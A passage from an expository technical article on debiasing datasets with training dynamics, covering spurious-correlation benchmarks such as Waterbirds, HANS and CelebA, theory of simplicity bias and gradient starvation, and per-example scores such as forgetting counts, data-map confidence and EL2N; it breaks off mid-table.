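# Using easy-to-learn and forgettable training examples to debias datasets: methods and effects on generalisation

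## Spurious correlations, minority examples and how robustness is measured

Debiasing a dataset with training dynamics means using the record of how a neural network learned each training example to find and then correct spurious correlations in the data. These are properties of the input that go with the right answer in the training set but do not determine it. A classifier that relies on them can score well on test data collected in the same way but fail once the correlation no longer holds. Researchers did most of the founding work between 2018 and 2024, mainly on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on ResNets, a family of image classifiers.

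The usual first example of a spurious correlation is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land, so a network could classify about 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

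### Groups and the two accuracies

The background in Waterbirds is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, while the bird is a core feature because it determines the label. In a majority example the spurious feature points to the correct label (a gull over the sea), and in a minority example it points to a wrong one (a gull in a bamboo forest). Many papers call these examples "bias-aligning" and "bias-conflicting". A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A group label is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to.

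The 4,795 training images divide into 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The counts come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, whose table swaps the names of the two birds and also those of the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues state that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

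"Minority" does not always mean "few". Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, make the idea precise with a ratio for each label $y$ and each value $a$ of the spurious feature:

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

Examples count as majority examples if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the feature is more common in their class than in the dataset as a whole, and as minority examples if it is below 1. For waterbirds on water the ratio is 0.95/0.26, or about 3.7, and for waterbirds on land it is about 0.07. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which being a woman is correlated with being blond, the largest group is women who are not blond. But their ratio is about 0.9, so by this definition they are weakly minority examples. The group on which models do badly is blond men, who are both rare and at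 odds with the correlation.

Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Every example has the same weight in this sum, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of it. Large networks still fit them. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, it classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and only 60.0% in its worst group. The network had fitted the minority examples without learning anything from them that generalised to new birds, so final training accuracy does not reveal the problem.

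These two test figures are the ones that the rest of the literature reports. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy among all groups. In-distribution accuracy is the accuracy on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data. With $p_g$ for the share of group $g$ in the training set,

$$\text{in-distribution accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,\text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g\,\text{acc}_g$$

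The weights $p_g$ matter for Waterbirds because the groups have different proportions in the test set than in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure, and then weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions. With these weights, the average can stay high even when accuracy in a small group is very low.

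The worst-group accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds varies widely, even with the same ResNet-50 architecture. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% after 300 passes over the data (epochs) and 6.7% after one. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report 68.8%. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% after choosing the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. A debiasing method that reaches 85% may therefore be a large improvement over standard training or no improvement at all, and only a baseline from the same study, tuned with the same care, can show which.

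### The language test beds

For language tasks, researchers often test whether a model relies on a spurious feature by using a challenge set, a separate test set built so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Lower accuracy on the challenge set than on the ordinary test set suggests that the model relied on the feature. Three pairs of ordinary and challenge sets are used repeatedly, and their original scores, all from 2019, are now outdated.

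MNLI (also written MultiNLI) consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is word overlap. When the second sentence reuses the words of the first, the answer is usually "entails". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. They also built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of these pairs. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Random guessing would score 50% on that half. The models of the time, including BERT, scored below 10% on it in most cases, although they did well on MNLI itself.

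MNLI has a second spurious feature, which HANS does not test, so a result on MNLI can concern either of two quite different features. Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence are correlated with the contradiction label. About 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but the absence of one hardly helps predict the label. Sagawa and colleagues used these words to split the data into six groups. BERT's average accuracy was 82.5%, and its accuracy on the worst group was 65.7%.

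Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has over 400,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to decide whether each pair are paraphrases. Word overlap is again the spurious feature. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only 20% of the roughly 1,000 QQP pairs built from exactly the same words are not paraphrases. Its challenge set, also called PAWS, has many pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on the PAWS pairs drawn from Quora. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), which proposed one of the debiasing methods covered later, reports nearly the same gap, 91.3% against 32.2%. The Quora part of PAWS has only 677 test pairs, so sampling error alone is around three or four points either way, and small differences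 between methods on it mean little.

In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the model receives a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. The spurious feature is the wording of the claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes" 83% of the time in the training data. A BERT model that never saw the evidence still reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common answer. They built a test set, FEVER-Symmetric, in which the wording of a claim doesn't reveal its label. For example, the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor comes with evidence that supports it. They add a second claim, that he is an American actor, with evidence altered to support it, and then also pair each claim with the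 other's evidence, which refutes it. Each claim therefore appears once with each label, and its wording alone predicts the label no better than chance. BERT scored 86.2% on the ordinary development set and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

### Test beds with known groups

The remaining datasets have group labels, at least for testing, and worst-group accuracy is the usual measure. Dharmasiri and colleagues list the group sizes given below.

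| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious feature | Groups | Smallest group in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4 | 56 (1.17%) |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 4 | 1,387 (0.85%) |
| CivilComments, coarse version | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 4 | 12,731 (4.73%) |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoor or outdoor scene | 4 | 196 (8.61%) |
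| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background and nearby object | 8 | 10 (0.12%) |
| Coloured MNIST | digit | colour | 100 | 13 (0.02%) |

In CelebA, 94% of the people labelled "blond" are women. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group, a wider gap than on Waterbirds.

A classifier trained on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, may flag harmless comments because they mention, say, Muslims or gay people. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, has 450,000 comments and combines each of eight identities with each label to form 16 groups. Many debiasing papers use a coarser version, which records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. The correlation between identity mentions and toxicity is mild compared with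 the correlation in Waterbirds. In the coarse training set, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) is a method for building datasets rather than a single dataset. It sorts natural photographs by what appears with the main object, so a researcher can, for example, train on cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, then change the proportions at test time. Other researchers have used different splits. *HSFM* (2026) describes training on cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, then testing both animals next to shelves, a setting absent from the training data. This tests performance on unfamiliar backgrounds rather than on rare groups, so the scores are not comparable with worst-group figures from the indoor/outdoor version.

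UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), was built with two spurious features to show that suppressing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on the other. Each image combines a car, a background and an object beside the car. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and the object each match the class with probability 0.95, independently of each other. Both match in about 90% of the images, and both mismatch in only 10 of the 4,000 training images of each class. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with standard training had an in-distribution accuracy of 98.5%. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points where only the background was misleading, 10.1 where only the object was, and 61.4 where both were. A test with only one misleading feature would therefore have made the network look fairly robust.

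Coloured MNIST, which adds colour to a standard set of handwritten digits, also exists in more than one version. The original, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has two classes and two colours, red and green, and its test set reverses the correlation between colour and class. The best possible model that ignores colour would reach only 75% accuracy on this version. Debiasing papers more often give each of the ten digits its own colour in most training images and test on digits in the wrong colours, as *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) does. The experimenter sets the strength of the correlation. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) uses training sets in which 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of images have the colour that matches their digit, so at the highest setting one image in 200 has the wrong colour. This makes coloured MNIST convenient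 for studying how methods behave as minority examples become rarer, though its single, obvious spurious feature makes it a poor substitute for real photographs.

### Why group labels are usually missing

Much of the problem is simple to fix when the training set has group labels. Idrissi and colleagues discarded examples at random until all groups were the same size and then trained in the standard way. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1% on Waterbirds and from 61.3% to 71.8% on CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which needs the same labels, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

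Outside benchmarks, those labels seldom exist. Annotating every example for the spurious feature as well as the class is expensive, and the right annotation is sometimes unclear, such as whether a dog on a porch is indoors or outdoors. More fundamentally, annotators can only mark a feature that somebody has already thought of. For example, in CXR-14, a collection of chest X-rays, most images that show a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which is the treatment for the condition, so a network can learn to detect patients whom doctors have already treated. The training images have no annotations for drains, so Izmailov and colleagues could not run group DRO on them.

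Training dynamics, the record of a model's predictions or losses on each training example over the course of training, offer a substitute. Recording them takes little computation beyond a training run and requires no knowledge of the feature in advance. The approach relies on the claim that networks tend to learn superficial features first, so that minority examples would be the ones a network learns late, forgets or gets wrong. The substitute is only partial so far. Idrissi and colleagues found that even methods that use no group labels in training needed them in the validation set. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered these methods' worst-group accuracy by 13 to 24 points.

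### The procedure in four steps

The methods differ in their details, but nearly all of them fit one sequence.

1. Record the dynamics. Train a scoring model, which need not be the model finally used, and log its prediction or loss on every training example as training proceeds. Then condense each log into a score, such as the number of times the model went from a right answer to a wrong one.
2. Check what the score has found. Examples with extreme scores may be minority examples, but they may also have wrong labels or simply be unusual, and these cases call for opposite treatment.
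3. Change the data or its weights. The options are to fine-tune the model a second time on the selected examples, to give them more weight in the loss, or to remove examples and train on the coreset, the subset that remains.
4. Test the new model on a challenge set or by worst-group accuracy, and measure its in-distribution accuracy too, since a gain on minority examples can come at the expense of the rest.

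## Why models learn superficial features first

Training dynamics can reveal a spurious feature only if the network learns it before the core feature. The usual explanation for this order is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple solutions first. Experiments and proofs support this explanation in controlled settings, but the order also depends on the strength of each feature, the amount of data and the optimiser.

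### How one feature holds back another

Take a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a network whose output $h$ is positive when it predicts $+1$. The margin $m = yh$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual loss for such a task, and the rate at which it falls as the margin grows, are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Each example's contribution to a change is weighted by the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label, so an example that the network already classifies correctly with confidence contributes almost nothing.

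Now suppose 95% of the examples are majority examples, as in Waterbirds, and the output is the sum of a part that depends on the background and a part that depends on the bird.

1. At the start the output is close to zero, so every example has a loss of $\log 2$ (about 0.693) and a pull of 1/2. All examples pull the bird part in the right direction. On the background part, 95% pull one way and 5% the other, which leaves 90% of the full pull.
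2. If the background is a sufficiently stronger signal than the bird, 90% of the pull is enough to make the background part grow faster.
3. As it grows, the majority examples lose their pull. A network that used only the background would stop changing once it gave probability 0.95 to the label that the background suggests. The majority would then pull with 0.95 × 0.05 and the minority with 0.05 × 0.95 in the opposite direction.
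4. At that point the total pull towards the bird is 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start, a fall of 81%. The minority examples make up 5% of the data but supply half of what remains.

In this simplified case, the loss is about 0.05 on each majority example and 3.0 on each minority example. A real network learns something about the bird in the meantime, so the gap is usually less clear. The remaining gradient can also lead a large network to memorise individual minority examples instead of learning what the birds look like. Without minority examples, the gradient towards using the bird would shrink towards zero as the network grew more confident.

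### Simplicity bias in controlled experiments

"Simple" needs a definition that does not depend on what networks learn first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, whose values fall into five intervals that alternate between the classes, needs four.

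They then built a dataset with one linear feature and 49 more complex 5-slab features, each enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised some of them so that they carried no information about the label. Randomising the linear feature left the network no better than chance at separating the classes, while randomising all the 5-slab features made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear feature was absent. The result was the same even with 249 complex features and a single simple one.

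The pattern also appeared with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten zero on a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten one on a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% when given only the photographs.

In these datasets the simple feature is always right, so there are no minority examples to make the network learn anything else. In an experiment closer to Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could classify only 95% of the examples, and combined it with 7-slab features that could classify all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and had a test accuracy of 94% to 95%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. The networks' training accuracy was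 between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions without learning the 7-slab features that explain them. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did much the same on Waterbirds.

Shah and colleagues hypothesised that natural spurious features are simple in this sense, but they didn't measure it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, and they supply a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer. The bias is also less extreme in the results on natural images, where networks prefer simple features but don't rely on them alone. A network that used only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong, but one given standard training for long enough correctly classifies more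 than half of the worst group in Waterbirds.

A different measure of complexity uses parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies feature learning with spurious correlations. A parity dataset from this line of work gives each input a core string and a spurious string, and the label is the parity of the core string. Shortening the spurious string makes the spurious feature simpler, so an experimenter can change the feature's complexity separately from its correlation with the label.

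### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a model learns first, and gradient starvation is the resulting loss of pull on the other features, as in the calculation above. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" and analysed data where one feature is always present and a second appears in only a fraction of the examples. In such data, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one.

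*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extends the idea from frequency to strength. In its simplest example, a network with 500 hidden units separates two curved clusters of points. If the clusters overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. If they are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, the network ignores the vertical axis almost entirely. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

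For the general case they write $s_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ for how strongly the trained network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if the examples couple them slightly. The proof covers binary classification in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is so wide that its output behaves as a linear function of its weights. A "feature" in this proof is a mathematical direction in the network's response to the data, which need not match anything a person would call a background or a bird.

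An intervention by Pezeshki and colleagues makes the mechanism more convincing. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. The penalty discourages extreme confidence, so examples that the network can classify by the strong feature still have some influence on training. On the two-class version of coloured MNIST, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The new network had learned the digits as well as the colour. It still scored 9.4%, the same as the network trained with weight decay, when the images contained only a misleading colour and no digit.

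On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. But the settings for the coloured MNIST experiment were chosen using the test environment, and the CelebA version had four settings to tune. These figures are good evidence that the core feature was available but under-learned, and weaker evidence that the penalty would work on a new dataset with an unknown spurious feature.

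### A theorem about early losses

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which the spurious feature wins at the start, and what this does to the loss of each kind of example. They use it to motivate a way of selecting training data, which belongs with the methods that discard examples. Let $\alpha$ be the share of majority examples and let $a_i$ be the spurious feature of example $i$, with $a_i = y_i$ for majority examples and $a_i = -y_i$ for minority examples. The theorem has four assumptions:

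- The network is in the neural tangent kernel regime. A fixed function $K(x_j, x_i)$, the kernel, then gives the effect that learning from example $i$ has on the output for example $j$.
- The initial output is zero on average over random starting weights.
- The output is the sum of a core part and a spurious part that share no weights, so the kernel also splits into two parts.
- The data follow a simple form of the spiked covariance model, in which a few strong directions stand out from the noise. Here there are two, with strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$, and the kernel is $K(x_j, x_i) = \beta_c y_j y_i + \beta_s a_j a_i$.

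At the start every example has an expected pull of 1/2 towards its own label. The output for example $j$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_j,x_i)\,y_i = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\beta_c\, y_j + \beta_s(2\alpha-1)\,a_j\Big)$$

The core term has its full strength because $y_i y_i = 1$ for every example. In the spurious term, each majority example adds 1 to the sum of $a_i y_i$ and each minority example subtracts 1, which leaves $\alpha - (1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - 1$ on average. The spurious part thus grows faster than the core part exactly when

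$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

At $\alpha = 0.95$ the factor is 0.9, and a spurious feature only 12% stronger than the core feature satisfies the condition. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the factor is 0.2, so the spurious feature must be more than five times as strong. In a balanced dataset the factor is zero, so the spurious feature cannot satisfy the condition however strong it is.

Multiplying the rate by $y_j$ gives the growth of the margin:

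$$\text{majority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta_c + \beta_s(2\alpha-1)\big), \qquad \text{minority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta_c - \beta_s(2\alpha-1)\big)$$

If the condition holds, the minority rate is negative. Theorem 1 follows: for some time after training starts, every majority example has a positive expected margin and a corresponding loss below $\log 2$, while every minority example has a negative expected margin and a corresponding loss above $\log 2$. For example, when $\beta_c = 1$, $\beta_s = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the majority margin grows at a rate of 1.4 and the minority margin falls at a rate of 0.4. After 0.1 units of time, the majority loss has fallen from its initial value of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to about 0.626, and the minority loss has risen from the same value to about 0.713.

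With the same strengths and $\alpha = 0.6$, the condition fails, and the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. Both losses now fall, but the minority loss falls more slowly. The condition therefore marks the point where minority losses begin to rise, but there is a gap between the two kinds of example whenever $\alpha$ is above one half. With real images, differences in how hard the birds are to classify can hide a small gap, so a weak spurious feature may have no visible effect on difficulty scores.

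Fazla and Hashemi also estimate how these rates change. Majority margins always grow more slowly as their losses shrink. Their formulas imply that, whenever the condition holds, the fall in minority margins also starts to slow immediately. The model thus predicts that the minority loss first rises and then levels off. It does not predict when the loss returns to $\log 2$, and it does not cover the later phase in which networks forget and relearn examples.

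In a second version of the model, each example has its own two strengths. The loss of minority example $k$ then rises at the start only if

$$\beta_{s,k}\, S_s > \beta_{c,k}\, S_c,$$

where $S_c$ is the sum of all core strengths, and $S_s$ is the sum of the spurious strengths of the majority examples minus that of the minority examples. A clear photograph of a gull in front of a blurred forest could satisfy the opposite inequality and have a falling loss from the first step. So a score based on early loss should miss some minority examples even when the theory is right.

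To check the theorem on a real network, Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average output for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output converged much faster for the background than for the bird. This supports the order that the theorem predicts, though only for the largest majority group, and it does not test the formula.

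### What counts as strength

The theorem does not establish what makes a feature strong. In the kernel, a feature's strength is how quickly the network can change its output along that feature, which nobody can determine just by looking at a photograph of a forest. The ratio of five at $\alpha = 0.6$ also depends on how one measures it.

In a toy experiment, Fazla and Hashemi trained a linear model on inputs with two coordinates, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$. They report that the behaviour of the minority loss changes where $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$ exceeds $\beta_c$. But the kernel of a linear model is the product of its inputs, so it depends on the squares of $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$, and the theorem would put the boundary at $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1) = \beta_c^2$. The experiment therefore supports the trade-off between strength and majority share better than the exact threshold.

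In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) had already found the same factor in a network outside the kernel regime, a two-layer convolutional network that cubes each filter's response. Each input consists of a core patch, a spurious patch and a noise patch in any order. The network learns the spurious feature first if $\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c^3$. The table gives the smallest ratio of spurious to core strength that satisfies each condition.

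| Majority share $\alpha$ | Factor $2\alpha-1$ | Kernel strength (Fazla and Hashemi) | Input scale, linear model | Input scale, cubic network (Deng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 1.71 |
| 0.50 | 0 | none | none | none |

In the cubic network a small lead also turns into a large one. If $x_t$ measures how well a filter matches a feature at step $t$, its growth follows

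$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the strength of the feature and the majority share. Growth speeds up as $x$ increases. If $A$ is twice as large for the background as for the bird and both start equal, the match with the bird has only about doubled by the time the match with the background becomes very large.

Deng and colleagues prove that at the end of this early phase the network has learned the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core feature. Its accuracy on new data from the same distribution is then $\alpha$, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 came close to this prediction after one pass over Waterbirds, but not after 300, so the analysis describes the first phase well but is of little use for the final model. By the same analysis, the network learns the core feature first if that feature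 is the stronger of the two, even from imbalanced data.

### When the order changes

None of the rates in Fazla and Hashemi's theorem depends on the number of training examples, because $n$ cancels. The final model can depend on it heavily. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the part of the expected length that depends on the choice of model is

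$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A model that uses the background is short but makes errors, so it wins when $N$ is small. A model that uses the bird wins once

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{bird}} - L_{\text{background}}}{D_{\text{background}} - D_{\text{bird}}}$$

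If the bird model needs 1,000 more bits but saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch to it comes at 10,000 examples. In that case, more data would make the network more robust.

More data can also lead a network to rely on a spurious feature. Some spurious features are complex, such as a large set of watermarks that reveal where each image came from. A network has to memorise the watermarks to use them, which helps only when there are many examples. At dataset sizes between the two thresholds, the network relies on the core feature. Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of coloured MNIST with digits, colours and watermarks, and report that the features the networks used changed in the order the theory predicts. The benchmark is partly artificial, and the theory concerns the model at the end of training, not the order in which it learns features during a run. Still, a network would probably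 learn complex spurious features late, so a method that looks for whatever the network learned first would miss them.

The optimiser can also affect the order in which a model learns features. Muon, which DeepSeek-V4 and other recent language models use, removes differences in size between the directions of each weight update. If the ordinary update matrix factorises as $USV^\top$, with the size of each direction in $S$, Muon applies approximately $UV^\top$. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that in deep linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

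They also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel added to each image in a position that gave away the label. The network relied mostly on the digit when trained with standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but ended up relying more on the pixel when trained with Muon. As the pixel was made brighter, the advantage passed from SGD to Muon. A single pixel is a very superficial feature, yet the network trained with SGD did not favour it while it was faint. It is therefore more accurate to say that gradient descent learns the strongest features first than that it learns the most superficial ones first. The pixel and the digit always indicated the same label in this training set, so the experiment does not show how Muon treats minority examples. But if Muon makes a network learn different features at more similar speeds, the early losses of a scoring model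 trained with it may separate majority from minority examples less clearly.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across artificial and natural datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They attribute the effect partly to minority examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence, which have the most influence on training.

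Models can also learn examples late for reasons other than a spurious feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group because that group is more complex for it, even when the groups are the same size and no obvious shortcut exists. A high early loss is therefore a reason to inspect an example, but does not by itself establish that the example contradicts a spurious feature.

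## Recording how each example is learned and turning the record into a score

A practitioner can compute several scores from the scoring model's log, including early loss. The common scores agree on most examples but differ in how they count late learning, forgetting and failure to learn, so the choice of score affects which examples a debiasing method acts on.

### Keeping the log

1. Give every training example a fixed identifier, because training shuffles the data in each epoch.
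2. Train the scoring model on the whole training set in the standard way.
3. At regular checks, store the probability that the model gives to each example's correct label, and whether that label had the highest probability.
4. When training stops, compute a score from each example's sequence of values and rank the examples by it.

The log takes up little space. MNLI has 392,703 training pairs, so five checks produce about two million probabilities, or some 8 megabytes.

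There are two ways to make the checks. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) logged the model's prediction for an example whenever it came up in a mini-batch, the small random set of examples used for one update of the weights. Training computes these predictions anyway, so logging them adds almost no computation. But the weights change between mini-batches, so examples in different mini-batches are checked against slightly different models, even within the same epoch.

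*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) defines its scores by the model's probabilities at the end of each epoch, so that every example is scored with the same weights. Taken literally, this definition requires a separate pass over the data after each epoch. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) describes such a pass over 60,000 examples every half epoch. A pass without weight updates takes roughly a third of the computation of training on the same data.

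### The formulas

Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability that the scoring model assigns to the correct label of example $i$ at check $t$, with $T$ checks in all. Let $c_{i,t}$ be 1 if the model classifies the example correctly at that check and 0 otherwise.

The first epoch learned is the first check with a correct prediction, and it is infinite if there is none:

$$L_i = \min\{t : c_{i,t} = 1\}$$

The number of forgetting events counts the changes from a correct to an incorrect prediction:

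$$F_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big[c_{i,t} = 1 \text{ and } c_{i,t+1} = 0\big]$$

An example that the model never classifies correctly would have a forgetting count of zero, the same as the easiest examples, so Toneva and colleagues rank it as if the model had forgotten it infinitely often.

Swayamdipta and colleagues use the mean and the standard deviation of the probabilities, which they call confidence and variability:

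$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{i,t}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_{i,t} - \mu_i\big)^2}$$

Confidence here refers to the correct label, so an example that the model gets wrong with great certainty has low confidence. A "data map" plots confidence against variability and has three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low values of both, and ambiguous examples have high variability. A coarser score, correctness, is the share of checks at which the model's prediction is correct.

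Data maps have a characteristic arch shape, and part of the reason is arithmetic. A probability is never smaller than its own square, so the mean of $p_{i,t}^2$ is at most $\mu_i$, and

$$\sigma_i^2 \le \mu_i - \mu_i^2 = \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

Only examples with middling confidence can therefore have very high variability.

The EL2N score comes from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. It compares the model's probabilities for all labels, $\mathbf{p}_{i,t}$, with the one-hot vector $\mathbf{y}_i$, which has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere:

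$$\text{EL2N}_i(t) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mathbf{p}_{i,t} - \mathbf{y}_i \big\rVert_2$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over separate training runs. Unlike the other scores, EL2N uses a single check, usually an early one. With two labels, it equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_{i,t})$ for a single run, so it ranks examples only by the probability of the correct label. With more labels, it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. For example, if a model with ten labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.1, the score is 1.27 when the remaining 0.9 all goes to one wrong label and 0.95 when it is spread evenly over all nine. A spurious feature often points to one wrong label, so EL2N should rank a minority example above an image that is only blurred, even if both have the same loss.

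Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, writes the formula with the squared length. Squaring doesn't change the ranking from a single run, but it can change the ranking when scores are averaged across runs. For example, a training example with lengths 0.2 and 1.0 in two runs has a lower average length than one with 0.65 in both, but a higher average squared length.

The cumulative loss adds up the usual classification loss over all checks:

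$$\text{CL}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_{i,t}$$

Cumulative loss is related to confidence but is far more sensitive to very low probabilities. If one of six probabilities falls from 0.1 to 0.01, confidence drops by 0.015, while cumulative loss rises by 2.3.

### Four examples over six epochs

The table shows the formulas applied to four invented examples from a two-label task, where a prediction is correct if the probability of the correct label is above 0.5. EL2N is calculated from a single run after epoch 2.

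| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
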